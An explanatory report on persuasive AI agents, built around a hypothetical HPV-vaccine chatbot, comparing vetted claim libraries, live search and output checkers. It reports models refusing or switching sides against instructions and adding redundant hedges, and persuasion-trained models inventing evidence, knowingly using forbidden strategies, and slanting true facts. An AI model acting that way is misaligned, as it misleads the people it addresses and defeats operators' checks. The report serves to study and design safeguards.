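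Their belief fell by 0.38 standard deviations relative to a comparison group. Some people in that group had talked to a model about something irrelevant, and others had read a fact sheet about the shooting. Because the figure combines the two, it does not measure how much more the conversation reduced belief than the fact sheet did. If the fact sheet also reduced belief, that difference was smaller than 0.38.

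No model in use that week could have learned about the shooting in training. The study's model must have received any specific facts through its instructions or a search, or managed largely without them, but the abstract does not specify which. If researchers wrote the facts into its instructions, the model was using a small closed library rather than open retrieval.

Specific facts seem to have been only part of the explanation. An analysis of the conversations indicated that the model succeeded by encouraging critical thinking and caution about what anyone could yet know, as well as by rebutting claims. After a second attempt on Trump's life in September 2024, people who had talked to the model in July were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new attempt. Facts about the first shooting could not have refuted rumours about the second, so these people had probably learned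 a more general caution.

This is encouraging for closed libraries. A library written before an event cannot contain facts about it, but it can contain advice that stays true, such as that first reports are often wrong and that investigators need time. If a rumour about a batch of HPV vaccine spreads overnight, the clinician does not need to know what happened before approving an entry that explains how regulators investigate such reports. Parents would still want to know whether their daughter's batch was affected, and answering that requires new information.

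### Retrieval in a formal debate

One experiment switched retrieval on and off while keeping the model and most of the system the same. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) built a debating platform called PERSUASIO and held 192 debates on British politics between 13 students and nine AI debaters. The nine were three versions each of GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. The versions were the plain model, a team of AI agents that shared the work of choosing a move and writing it, and that team with retrieval added.

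The program retrieved political statements from a fixed argument graph, which scored each one for how left- or right-wing it was. It picked statements by similarity in meaning and political leaning, not by whether they were true. It used some to build a political persona for the debater and others as examples of suitable attacks or supporting reasons.

Robinson and colleagues measured success by judged persuasiveness and by a formal score. For judged persuasiveness, 3,234 people compared pairs of short excerpts and chose the speaker with the more persuasive arguments. For the formal score, the platform recorded who won under a set of debating rules. A speaker can make a claim, ask why the opponent believes something, give a reason, concede a point or withdraw a claim. A speaker loses by conceding the opponent's opening claim or withdrawing their own. Both scores run from 0 for the weakest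 of the 22 debaters to 1 for the strongest.

| Team of agents using | Judged persuasiveness, without → with retrieval | Formal score, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.69 → 0.62 |
| Grok 3 | 0.92 → 0.99 | 0.77 → 0.57 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.77 → 0.85 | 0.70 → 0.75 |

Judges found all three teams more persuasive with retrieval, but the formal score fell for two teams and rose slightly for the third. Debaters' rankings also differed widely between the two measures. Judges ranked all nine AI debaters above every student for persuasiveness. The student who came first on the formal score ranked only fifteenth with the judges.

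However, the formal score is a weak measure of how well a model argues. Each AI debater decided whether it had conceded or withdrawn a claim, so a model that rarely conceded could avoid defeat, and one that conceded easily could lose a debate it was winning. The researchers did not calculate how much the rankings might vary by chance, and with 22 debaters, a few results could move a debater several places. Retrieval may have weakened Grok 3's arguments, or the new persona may just have made it more likely to concede.

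The other measure has a different weakness, since the judges compared excerpts and nobody recorded whether reading them changed the judges' minds. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* warns that people can view a message more favourably without changing their attitudes. The experiment therefore shows that retrieving ready-made arguments can make an agent sound better. It did not test live search, because the collection was fixed, and it provides little evidence about facts, because the program retrieved arguments.

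### The missing comparison

None of these studies randomly assigned listeners to either an agent with a vetted library or one with live search. The closest is the earlier experiment that compared a bot using stored arguments with one using Wikipedia, but Wikipedia is a single, edited encyclopaedia and very different from the open web.

The health service could run the trial with three versions of the HPV agent that share the same model and instructions:

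- The fixed-library version uses the 60 claims that the clinician approved before the trial.
- The updated-library version starts with the same claims, but the clinician corrects them every day and adds entries about anything new.
- The search version looks for its claims on the live web.

Comparing the two libraries would show how much fresh facts add to persuasion. Comparing the updated library with live search would show what search adds beyond freshness, including the effects of its wider coverage and its errors. The service would also have to control the number of claims, because the search version might be more persuasive just by making more of them. It could limit all three versions to two claims per reply in half of the conversations and set no limit in the rest.

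The service should count appointments and injections as well as asking parents what they intend to do, because the Chinese chatbot raised bookings without significantly changing stated willingness. It should also question parents again after a month. Clinicians should check the claims in the messages without knowing which version produced each one, and a short quiz could test whether parents' beliefs are accurate afterwards.

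All three versions should tell parents the same thing about who runs the agent and what it is for. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found what its title states, and a parent who suspects an agenda may discount true and false claims alike. Experiments do not always match real use in what people are told about the agent. Nature Asia reports that participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them. According to the study's supplement, however, the American participants read beforehand that the AI was neutral and were told in the debriefing that it had been instructed to persuade them.

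The trial would need a lot of parents. For a standard comparison of two averages, the number needed in each version is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome and Δ is the smallest difference the trial should be able to detect. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. Suppose that intentions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting a difference of 2.3 points, the advantage of the information prompt over the basic one, would take about 1,200 parents per version. A 1-point difference would take about 6,300, and the 0.4 points that the library's gaps might cost would take about 39,000.

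A trial with a few hundred parents could easily find no significant difference even if search gave the agent a useful advantage, so the health service should decide in advance how much persuasion it would give up to keep claims vetted. The trial would also give some parents medical claims that nobody had checked. A nurse could read the search version's conversations each day and call any parent who had received a harmful answer, but some parents might act on the answer first.

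## Keeping an agent within its permitted claims

A trial of the HPV agent's fixed library would reveal little if the agent kept making claims from outside it. The simplest way to impose the limit is to paste the 60 claims into the model's instructions and tell it to assert nothing else. An operator can also tell it to be accurate, as Costello and colleagues did in one experiment. But these instructions only make unwanted claims less likely and don't rule them out.

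Even the newest models add information that is not in the document they are summarising. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites a Vectara leaderboard that tests how faithfully models summarise a supplied document, a task that involves no persuasion. On the October 2026 leaderboard, the latest models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2%.

### Training that rewards only persuasion

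In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models argue from a fixed list of evidence. They used 1,221 trials held at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. One language model played the prosecutor and received the evidence as a numbered list, with the instruction "Be honest about what you present". It had three turns to convince a second model, the juror, that the defendant was guilty. After each turn the juror reported a probability of guilt, which started at 0.5 for a neutral juror and 0.1 for a stubborn one.

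The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two small open-weight models as prosecutors, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B (about 4 and 8 billion parameters). In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score here was the change in the juror's belief, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

Training made the 4B and 8B models much more persuasive. With a stubborn juror, the average rise in belief increased from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. Invented evidence also increased, from about one claim per game before training to more than six after 100 training steps. In a case about a sailor's stolen bag of clothes, the trained 4B model invented a handwritten confession and a pub surveillance video timed at 8:17 p.m. Neither was on the evidence list, and video did not exist at the time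 of the case.

The model invented evidence in 73% of games after training against a neutral juror, and in nearly all games after training against a stubborn one. This is worrying for the health service, because a hesitant parent is more like the stubborn juror than the neutral one. The model also invented evidence in two settings outside its training, selling a house and giving nutrition advice.

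Lying probably worked better in the experiment than it would with real people. The researchers had told the juror that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true, so an invented confession counted for as much as a real one. A parent might doubt a surprising claim or look it up. The model could also have scored well with honest methods, since logical argument was associated with larger shifts in belief across 8,800 games. But so were misrepresentation and false information, and the score did not favor honest methods over them.

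It is uncertain how far the result applies to the large models that operators use. A 14-billion-parameter version behaved similarly, but Wei and colleagues trained nothing larger, and no human played the juror. An operator who only writes prompts creates a weaker incentive than one who trains on results. But a campaign that tries ten prompts and keeps the one that brings in the most donations also selects for persuasion alone, and it may end up with the prompt that produces the most invented claims.

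### Whether the models recognised their inventions

Wei and colleagues call an invented claim deception if the model recognises that the evidence does not support it but presents it anyway, and hallucination if the model takes it to be supported. To tell the two apart, they collected invented claims from before, halfway through and after training, and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. They asked once outside the game and once during it, at the point just before the model had made the claim.

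The models recognised some inventions and accepted others as real evidence, so both explanations seem to apply. Inventions from late in training were easier to spot, presumably because they were more blatant. But on a fixed set of inventions, models with more training were worse at spotting them. The models also made more mistakes during the game than outside it. A model that recognises a false claim when asked may not have represented it as false while writing it, so these tests cannot show how much of the invention was deception.

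The researchers next trained the prosecutors to detect fabrications while still rewarding them for persuasion. Detection became almost perfect, but the number of misaligned strategies per game hardly changed. "Misaligned" covers 11 kinds of behaviour, including false information, threats and telling the juror what to believe. An operator should therefore not rely on the persuading model to check itself, even if it does well on a fact-checking test.

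### Penalties in training

Wei and colleagues also tried a longer prompt that listed 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones and explicitly banned inventing evidence. Before any training, this reduced the number of misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4B model and 13.8% for the 8B model. Having the models first imitate clean example games helped more. Both benefits faded once training rewarded persuasion, and the models sometimes correctly identified a strategy as forbidden in their written reasoning just before using it.

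Changing the score worked better. A second model audited each game, and the researchers deducted 0.3 for each kind of misaligned strategy it found:

score = final belief − starting belief − 0.3 × (kinds of misaligned strategy used)

After 200 training steps, misaligned strategies had fallen by 56.7% for the 4B model and 55.3% for the 8B model. When the models had also imitated clean games by GPT-5.4-mini, the reductions were 72.1% and 60.5%. But the penalties also reduced the gains in persuasion. Training with penalties but no imitation increased the shift in the juror's belief by 27.3% and 26.0%, compared with about 76% and 132% for training on persuasion alone.

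The penalties reduced coercion more than distortion of the facts, possibly in part because of how the formula calculates them. If an invention raises the juror's belief by more than 0.3, the gain still outweighs the deduction. The deduction also depends on which kinds of strategy the model uses, not how often it uses them, so further invented claims after the first add no penalty. A larger penalty for each invention might work better, but it would still only make inventions rarer.

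### Checking the draft before the user sees it

An output check is a program outside the persuading model that compares each drafted claim with the permitted claims. It doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. For the HPV agent it could work like this:

1. Split the drafted reply into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, find the library item with the most similar meaning.
3. Test entailment, which means asking whether anyone who accepts the library item must also accept the drafted claim.
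4. If so, pass the claim. If not, but the item deals with the same point, replace the claim with the item's approved wording. If no item is close, drop the claim.
5. If the reply no longer answers the question, offer a call from the nurse.

Suppose the agent drafts "The vaccine prevents about 90% of HPV-associated cancers, and most girls in your daughter's class have had it." The program keeps the first half, which matches the library, and removes the second, which doesn't. Splitting a draft into separate claims can be difficult because questions can contain claims too, as in "Did you know that most of her classmates have had it?" If the program doesn't check questions, it will miss the claim that most of her classmates have been vaccinated.

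The entailment test can go wrong in two ways. It can pass a claim that the library does not support, which may mislead a parent, or reject a claim that the library does support, which makes the agent less helpful. Researchers usually combine the two in a single score:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of supported claims passed + share of unsupported claims caught)

The standard benchmark for checkers, LLM-AggreFact, has 29,320 test claims from 11 collections, and each claim comes with a source document and a human label. Checkers are scored by balanced accuracy, so one that passes every claim gets 50%. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the GauntletScore checker, reported a score of 79.5% for it. The best published single model scored about the same. Progress has been slow. *HalluGuard* (2025) gives 77.6% for a general model with 32 billion parameters, and *ThinknCheck*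 (2026) reports 78.1% for a checker with only 1 billion.

GauntletScore passed 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over the 11 collections. If 10% of the HPV agent's drafted claims were unsupported and the checker did equally well on them, it would pass about 737 supported and 23 unsupported claims out of every 1,000 drafted. The share of unsupported claims would fall from 10% to 3%, but the checker would also block about 240 claims, two-thirds of them supported. A parent who read 12 claims in a conversation would still have about a 31% chance of seeing at least one unsupported claim, if the errors are independent.

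Messages should be easier to check against the clinician's library than against a long article, but perhaps only slightly. GauntletScore's balanced accuracy was 81.0% on documents of under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 or more. Accuracy varied far more between collections, from 60% to 91%, so the health service would need to test a checker on its own messages.

Small errors in otherwise correct text are the hardest to catch. On summaries of news articles, the checker GauntletScore caught only 33 of 57 unsupported claims. Hobbs and Hinson describe the typical case as a summary with one detail wrong, such as a quantity or which side did what. In a message about vaccines, that detail could be the dose or the age limit. On claims from Wikipedia, the checker was too strict. It passed only 71% of supported claims, often because it rejected a fair paraphrase or a claim with a trivial detail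 missing.

A strict checker is more practical for an agent with an argument library, because the agent can use approved text when a claim is rejected. Two of the models in GauntletScore both rated the claim as supported with high confidence in 20% of cases, and they were right in 98.7% of those. The HPV agent could pass only claims that meet this standard and use the clinician's wording for the rest. Parents would get stiffer prose but lose almost no information. An agent with open retrieval has no approved text to fall back on, so when the checker wrongly rejects a claim, the user loses that information.

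### PersuaBot

*Zero-shot Persuasive Chatbots with LLM-Generated Strategies and Information Retrieval* (Furumai, Legaspi and colleagues, 2024) describes PersuaBot, an early persuasive agent with a check of this kind, built on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. PersuaBot lets the model draft freely, splits the draft by the purpose of each part, and checks the factual claims against a closed collection of web pages. If a claim fails, the program looks for a real fact that serves the same purpose.

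In one example, the model drafts a request for a donation to Save the Children and invents a girl, Maria, whom the charity rescued from poverty. A search for "Maria" would find nothing useful, so the program searches for an inspiring story about a child the charity has helped. It finds Maha and Maya, two sisters in Yemen injured by a landmine, and the model rewrites the whole reply around them. If the search finds nothing, the program drops that part of the argument.

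Furumai and colleagues had 160 people each chat with one of four fundraising bots, 40 people per bot, and rate it. Other workers checked 465 claims from the conversations.

| Chatbot | Claims supported | Rated persuasiveness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| PersuaBot | 94.3% | 3.9 |
| A chatbot designed for factual accuracy | 88.8% | 3.1 |
| A hand-designed fundraising chatbot | 79.9% | 3.3 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 76.1% | 3.5 |

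PersuaBot was much more accurate than GPT-3.5. It also scored 0.4 points higher on persuasiveness, but with 40 people per bot, that difference could be chance. The participants were playing a role, so their ratings do not show that anyone would have donated more. In tests with simulated users, PersuaBot was about as persuasive as the unchecked models. Replacing false claims with true ones therefore does not seem to make an agent much less persuasive, which agrees with what Hackenburg and colleagues found in political conversations.

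Deleting unsupported claims without replacing them can lead a model to invent new ones. This happened with the accuracy-focused bot, because the model still tried to write a persuasive reply from what remained of its drafts.

PersuaBot has a related weakness. The model rewrites the reply after the check and nothing examines the result, so the check should come last. With 94.3% of claims supported, a conversation with 12 claims would have about an even chance of including an unsupported one. The collection was also the charity's own website, so "supported" meant only that a claim matched the website. When a user worried about misuse of donations, PersuaBot replied that 85% of spending went to programmes, which is the charity's own figure.

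*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes AI Realtor, a more recent system that writes persuasive descriptions of houses. Before the model starts writing, the system gives it each house's price, size and number of rooms. The system uses predictions about the house's appeal mainly to choose what to emphasise. People and GPT-4o checked the descriptions and found few hallucinations, fewer than in those written by human estate agents. The comparison may be unfair to the estate agents, who could have known things about a house that were missing from the data.

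### How rewording changes a vetted claim

A model can change the meaning of an approved sentence when rewording it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences reporting scientific findings. Another model judged that 38% to 64% of the paraphrases sounded more or less certain than the original. The range was 24% to 38% for sentences from radiology reports, and 13% to 27% when the models simplified those sentences for patients, which is the task closest to the HPV agent's. These percentages are rough because people often disagree about which of two sentences sounds more certain. The direction of the changes is more informative, with most of the models raising certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

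Bigger models did not reliably solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 raised the certainty of 17% of the radiology sentences, compared with 20% for the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. When Haiku paraphrased its own output five times in a row, the figure reached 40%. An agent that repeats a point later in a conversation should therefore return to the library's text instead of rewording its own earlier message.

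Models also apply findings to more people than the study covered. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. One original reported that two doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people on certain existing treatments. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

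For 100 medical articles, the odds that a summary contained such a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for expert writers. The researchers counted any shift from "was" to "is" as broader, even when the evidence justified it, and they tested models that are now old. Summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the original abstracts.

Simple remedies have had mixed results. In Peters and Chin-Yee's tests, telling models not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Setting output randomness to zero made broad conclusions less common in the same tests, but Belem and colleagues found that it made changes in certainty more common. When they explicitly told models to preserve certainty, increases and decreases became about equally frequent, but roughly 40% of the rewrites still changed the certainty of the original.

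Some recent models make the opposite error and add needless qualifications when an operator asks for caution. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models revise paragraphs from computer science papers to hold up under peer review. GPT-6 Astra softened 38% of the claims and retracted 7.9%. Two doctoral students checked the retractions against the full papers and found most of them justified, but most of the added qualifications were redundant. When asked only to polish the text, the models added almost no such qualifications. If a health service tells its agent to be scrupulous, the agent might therefore add doubts that the clinician never approved, and a hesitant parent could take these as a reason to refuse.

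### One HPV claim, reworded twice

Suppose the HPV library contains this entry, based on an invented trial: "In a four-year trial, vaccinated women who had never had HPV developed fewer precancerous changes of the cervix than unvaccinated women. The vaccine may also help women who have already been infected." A mother asks whether the vaccine would help her older daughter, who is 22 and has had HPV.

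The agent could faithfully reword the claim as "It may help her. The clearest result is for women who have never had HPV. In a four-year trial, those who got the vaccine developed fewer precancerous changes of the cervix than those who didn't." The order and tone are new, but the mother still learns that the main result does not cover her daughter.

An unfaithful one would be: "Yes, the vaccine prevents cervical cancer, and it helps women who have already had HPV." It is shorter and more reassuring, and it changes four things:

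| Part of the claim | Clinician's wording | Unfaithful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the main result | Those who had never had HPV | All women |
| Outcome | Fewer precancerous changes | No cervical cancer |
| Period | Four years | Unlimited |
| Effect after infection | May help | Helps |

The search in step 2 of the output check would match this sentence to the right entry, because they share a topic and most of their words. A weak entailment test might then pass it. *ThinknCheck* reports that one training method taught a checker to accept claims that reused the source's phrasing, and an agent writing from a library constantly reuses the library's phrasing.

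A better test would check each row of the table separately, to see whether the draft matches the entry on group, outcome, period and degree of certainty. Checking smaller pieces seems to help. Of 15 claims about news articles that GauntletScore judged correctly and one of its component models got wrong, eight depended on reading a summary one sentence at a time. The operator can also flag words that strengthen a claim but do not appear in the entry. *RIGOURATE* (2026) found that the more a scientific claim overstated its evidence, the more it used words such as "will", "guaranteed", "fully" and "completely". A word list would miss the change from "may help" to "helps", though, so it can only supplement the entailment test.

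### Templates and verbatim replies

The operator can avoid most of these problems by having the model choose from templates instead of wording the claims itself. A template is an approved sentence with gaps, such as "The next free appointment at [clinic] is on [date]." After the model chooses one, a program fills the gaps from the booking system. This suits facts that change too fast for a clinician to re-approve. The wording is fixed, but the program can still insert the wrong clinic's date or pair one vaccine's name with another's figure. The clinician should approve which values may appear together, and the program should take them all from the same record. A template gives no more protection than a prompt if the model is allowed to write its own text in a gap.

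Verbatim replies leave even less room for error. The model reads the parent's message and returns only the number of a library entry, and the program prints the clinician's text. The model therefore can't add an invented statistic or drop a "may" from that text, however the developer trained it. This protection holds only while the program sends users no other kind of reply, such as the generated replies that Tessa's vendor added.

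Prepared replies are inflexible. A parent who asks the same question twice gets the same paragraph twice, and the agent cannot adapt a reply that only loosely fits a worry. Approving three wordings of each claim would reduce the repetition, but the clinician would then have to keep 180 texts up to date instead of 60. For common worries, prepared replies may lose little persuasive force, since readers in Chalaguine's test rated them about as convincing as ChatGPT's.

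The HPV agent also greets parents and expresses sympathy in its own words, which can include claims. If it writes "You have nothing to worry about" and then prints an accurate entry on side effects, the parent has received a claim that nobody approved alongside the vetted one. The operator can run the output check on the free text or replace it with a few dozen approved phrases. Neither measure ensures that the model picks the right entry. If a parent asks about rare side effects, the model could return the number of an entry on how many cancers the vaccine prevents, and the program would print that entry word for word.

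## Misleading people with claims that are all true

Suppose a mother asks the HPV agent whether the vaccine has side effects. The program replies with two library entries, which say that regulators first licensed the vaccine in 2006 and that doctors have since given hundreds of millions of doses. Both entries are true, and the clinician vetted them. The mother will probably conclude that there are no side effects worth mentioning, although many girls get a sore arm and some faint. An output check would pass the reply because every sentence matches the library word for word.

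### Paltering compared with lying

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines paltering as "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". It differs from lying by commission, which is saying something false, and from lying by omission, which is staying silent while the other person believes something false. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer asks whether a used car has ever had problems, and the car has twice failed to start in the past year. A seller who says no is lying. A seller who replies that the car drives smoothly and started last week in freezing weather is paltering, and so is the agent in its reply to the mother.

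People are more willing to palter, or mislead with true statements, than to lie. In one experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car and chose between an honest reply and a misleading one. When the misleading reply was a palter, 71% chose it, compared with 55% when it was a lie, even though the lie gave them a better chance of a sale and a cash bonus.

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, can mislead almost as well as lying. Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated face to face with a buyer, who was secretly working for the researchers. The students asked whether the buyer planned commercial development, which would have made the land worth more. When the buyer admitted it, 92% of students believed that commercial development was planned, compared with 3% when the buyer lied and 8% when the buyer truthfully said, "We have only ever developed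 residential property before." The lowest price that students would accept averaged $53.6 million after the admission, $46.5 million after the palter and $45.2 million after the lie.

Once the students learned the buyer's real plan, they rated the palterer's honesty at 3.0 out of 7 and the liar's at 2.3, a difference that could be chance. Palterers judge themselves more kindly than the people they mislead do. In another experiment, people who imagined paltering about a car rated their own ethics at 3.4 out of 7, while people who imagined being the buyer gave the seller 2.5. People also rated their own paltering as less ethical when it answered a direct question, which is how it would usually happen in the HPV agent's conversations. A mother whose daughter fainted might feel deceived even if the health service felt it had been honest because it had checked every claim.

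Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, has faced allegations of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. Three of her four co-authors state on *Living #49*, a Many Co-Authors page about who handled this paper's data, that she helped collect data only for a survey of executives, which is not among the results above; the fourth did not know.

### Promoting conspiracy theories with accurate claims

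In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report the largest test of whether instructing a model to be truthful stops it from misleading people. Across four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a language model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

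Three of the experiments used GPT-4o. The prompt allowed the model to invent evidence in two of them, and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments in the other. The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all of which were allowed to invent evidence.

| Model arguing for the theory | Instruction about evidence | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | May invent | 26.5% | +13.6 |
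| Standard GPT-4o | May invent | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o | Accurate claims only | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May invent | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | May invent | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | May invent | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | May invent | 3.6% | −14.0 |

The truth instruction had little effect on standard GPT-4o when it argued against the theories. The model lowered belief by 12.9 points without the instruction and 11.0 points with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

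When GPT-4o argued for the theories, the instruction reduced its effect by 7.3 points, from 11.9 to 4.6. Part of this reduction came from the 14.8% of conversations in which the model did not try to promote the theory as ordered. In these it often presented accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points on average. In the other 85.2%, the model did promote the theory and kept 64% of the standard effect, or about 7.6 points. Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to non-compliance, but weaker arguments seem to have mattered at least as much. By a rough calculation, weaker arguments account for a little over 4 of the 7.3 points and non-compliance for about 3.

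The split is uncertain, because the model probably changed sides most often on theories with little true evidence for them. If so, the 64% comes from theories that were easier to support truthfully. The researchers also recruited the two groups separately instead of assigning people at random. They treat the truth experiment as exploratory.

Some of the effect remained even though the fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false. The researchers think the model was paltering. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context, or put true claims side by side to imply something false. For example, a model promoting the theory that governments spray chemicals from aircraft could truthfully say that the US military secretly seeded clouds during the Vietnam War and that aircraft trails can linger for hours.

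The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the accuracy of the claims and did not count misleading statements. Some false claims also remained, roughly 0.7 per conversation (5.9% of about 12 checkable claims). These probably do not explain the whole effect, since belief still rose by 5.1 points in the most accurate quarter of conversations.

The fact-checker was Perplexity's Sonar Pro, a language model with live web search. Its verdicts tend to match those of professional fact-checkers, but it could repeat an error from a web page, especially on obscure claims that few people except believers write about. It also scored each claim separately, so even a perfect fact-checker used this way would have passed the two statements about clouds and aircraft trails.

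Of the newer models, GPT-5.2 lowered belief because it argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote it, and refused in another 15.6%. Claude Opus 4.6's share of false claims was about half of Grok 4's, and it moved belief about as far. None of the four received the truth instruction, so the comparison does not measure how well newer models can mislead with accurate claims. GPT-5.2's reluctance to promote a conspiracy theory may not extend to milder errors, and it might still let a mother believe that her daughter can skip cervical screening.

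Satisfaction surveys would be a poor way to catch such an agent, because when GPT-4o could invent evidence, people rated its arguments for the theory as stronger than its arguments against it. People were more careful about what they would say publicly in the experiment with newer models. Arguing for a theory had little effect on what they said they would post on social media, while arguing against it cut the share who would post in support by 23.9 percentage points.

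The false beliefs were easy to correct. After a second conversation that rebutted the false claims, people who had talked to the version without safeguards believed the theory 5.8 points less than at the start. A palter misleads using only true claims, so a correction has to supply the missing context instead of rebutting a false claim.

### What a goal changes when the facts are fixed

GPT-4o could draw on anything it remembered. An agent with a closed library has fewer facts to choose from. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tests an extreme case, with only six facts in each of its 160 scenarios. In each scenario, someone faces a decision, such as a family choosing health insurance. Three of the facts favour what an institution wants and three count against it.

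A model summarised the same facts twice, from the same list in the same order. One prompt asked for a neutral summary. The other gave the model a role and a goal, for example to increase enrolment in the insurance plan, but did not tell it to mislead anyone. The researchers tested 12 configurations, some of them the same model with and without extended reasoning, and compared each pair of summaries on five measures:

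- Selection is whether the summary includes more of the favourable facts than of the adverse ones.
- Emphasis is how much of the text goes to each side.
- Ordering is how often a favourable fact comes before an adverse one.
- Specificity is how many of the original numbers the summary keeps.
- Framing is whether the wording makes a fact look better or worse for the institution than a neutral wording would.

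The formula for selection is

selection = (favourable facts included ÷ all favourable facts) − (adverse facts included ÷ all adverse facts)

A summary that includes all three favourable facts and two of the three adverse ones scores 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The effect of the goal is this score minus the neutral summary's score.

Having a goal hardly changed which facts the models included. They included 99.6% of adverse facts in neutral summaries and 98.5% when they had a goal. The largest drop for any configuration was from 99.2% to 95.8%, for Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. The models also left out few numbers.

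Order and wording changed much more. When models had a goal, the chance that a favourable fact came before an adverse one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The framing score, which runs from −1 to 1, rose by 0.20, with significant increases for all 12 configurations. Emphasis shifted significantly for seven of the 12. GPT-5.4 and its smaller version changed least overall, but bigger models and extended reasoning did not reliably reduce these changes.

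One pair of summaries described an insurance plan that could cost a family up to $8,900 a year out of pocket. The neutral summary stated the figure and warned that costs could be hard to predict. The summary written with a goal called it "just $8,900". The plan covered care outside its network only in emergencies, which the same summary called an "emergency safety net". That summary included all six facts, so a checker that only looked for missing facts would have passed it.

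To test whether the scores reflected what readers would find misleading, two people reviewed the 25 highest-scoring and 25 lowest-scoring pairs of summaries. They could see all six facts but not which prompt had produced which summary. In 56% of their judgements on the high-scoring pairs and 14% on the low-scoring pairs, they found that the summary written with a goal gave too favourable an impression.

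### Why a larger library leaves more room

Six facts fit easily into a short summary, so the models had little need to leave any out. A chat has no room for a library of 60 claims. If the HPV agent makes 12 claims in a conversation, it must leave out 48, or 288 if the library holds 300. An operator can therefore take little reassurance from the small selection effect that Giannouris and colleagues found.

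Suppose 40 of the 60 claims favour vaccination and the other 20 are cautions about side effects, limits or exceptions. An agent that uses 8 favourable claims and 4 cautions gets a selection score of 8/40 − 4/20 = 0. If it uses 12 favourable claims and no cautions, it scores 12/40 − 0/20 = 0.30. An agent picking 12 claims at random would leave out every caution only about once in 250 conversations, so a health service that found many such conversations would have reason to investigate.

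Parents' questions are not random, though, and a parent who asks only about prices and clinics might not need any cautions. A fairer test would follow JANUS and give the same questions to a version of the agent with no goal. The formula also weights every fact equally, so leaving out a serious allergy warning counts the same as leaving out a remark about sore arms.

How much an agent can mislead people with true claims depends mostly on how many claims could answer the same question. If the library has one entry on fainting, a parent who asks about fainting gets that entry, but if it has ten, the agent can always choose the most reassuring. Adding entries improves coverage but also gives the agent more ways to slant an answer. An agent with open retrieval has the most ways to do this, since it can pick from the whole web.

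A campaign can also select claims before the agent says anything, by stocking its library only with those that favour its candidate. The library then has no adverse facts for the agent to omit, so the formula would divide by zero and cannot be calculated. Someone has to compare the library with outside evidence to find what is missing.

### Judging which statements mislead

Palters may be hard to catch by having a person or a model read the replies. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that misleading statements were linked to persuading people successfully but were hard to identify. In their experiments, language models and people argued for right or wrong answers to puzzles, mostly about physics and probability. The researchers labelled the tactics in 3,563 conversations and counted a statement as misleading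 if it was technically true but would encourage the wrong answer.

When a model disagreed with someone's initial answer, its odds of winning them over were 1.51 times as high in conversations with misleading statements as in those without. A 60% success rate without them would correspond to about 69% with them. But the researchers did not assign the tactics at random, and when they looked only at each persuader's opening message, flattery was the only tactic that predicted success. Only 51 conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, so the result is weak evidence about paltering by an agent that cannot lie.

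Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 140 conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.36 for misleading statements and between 0.48 and 0.86 for every other tactic. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found even less agreement among members of the public who labelled AI replies for paltering, vague wording, empty rhetoric and unverified claims. Their scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.18 on a similar scale. An AI judge matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time, and always did when at least 80% of people agreed. It could therefore catch blatant cases, but subtler ones may have no settled answer.

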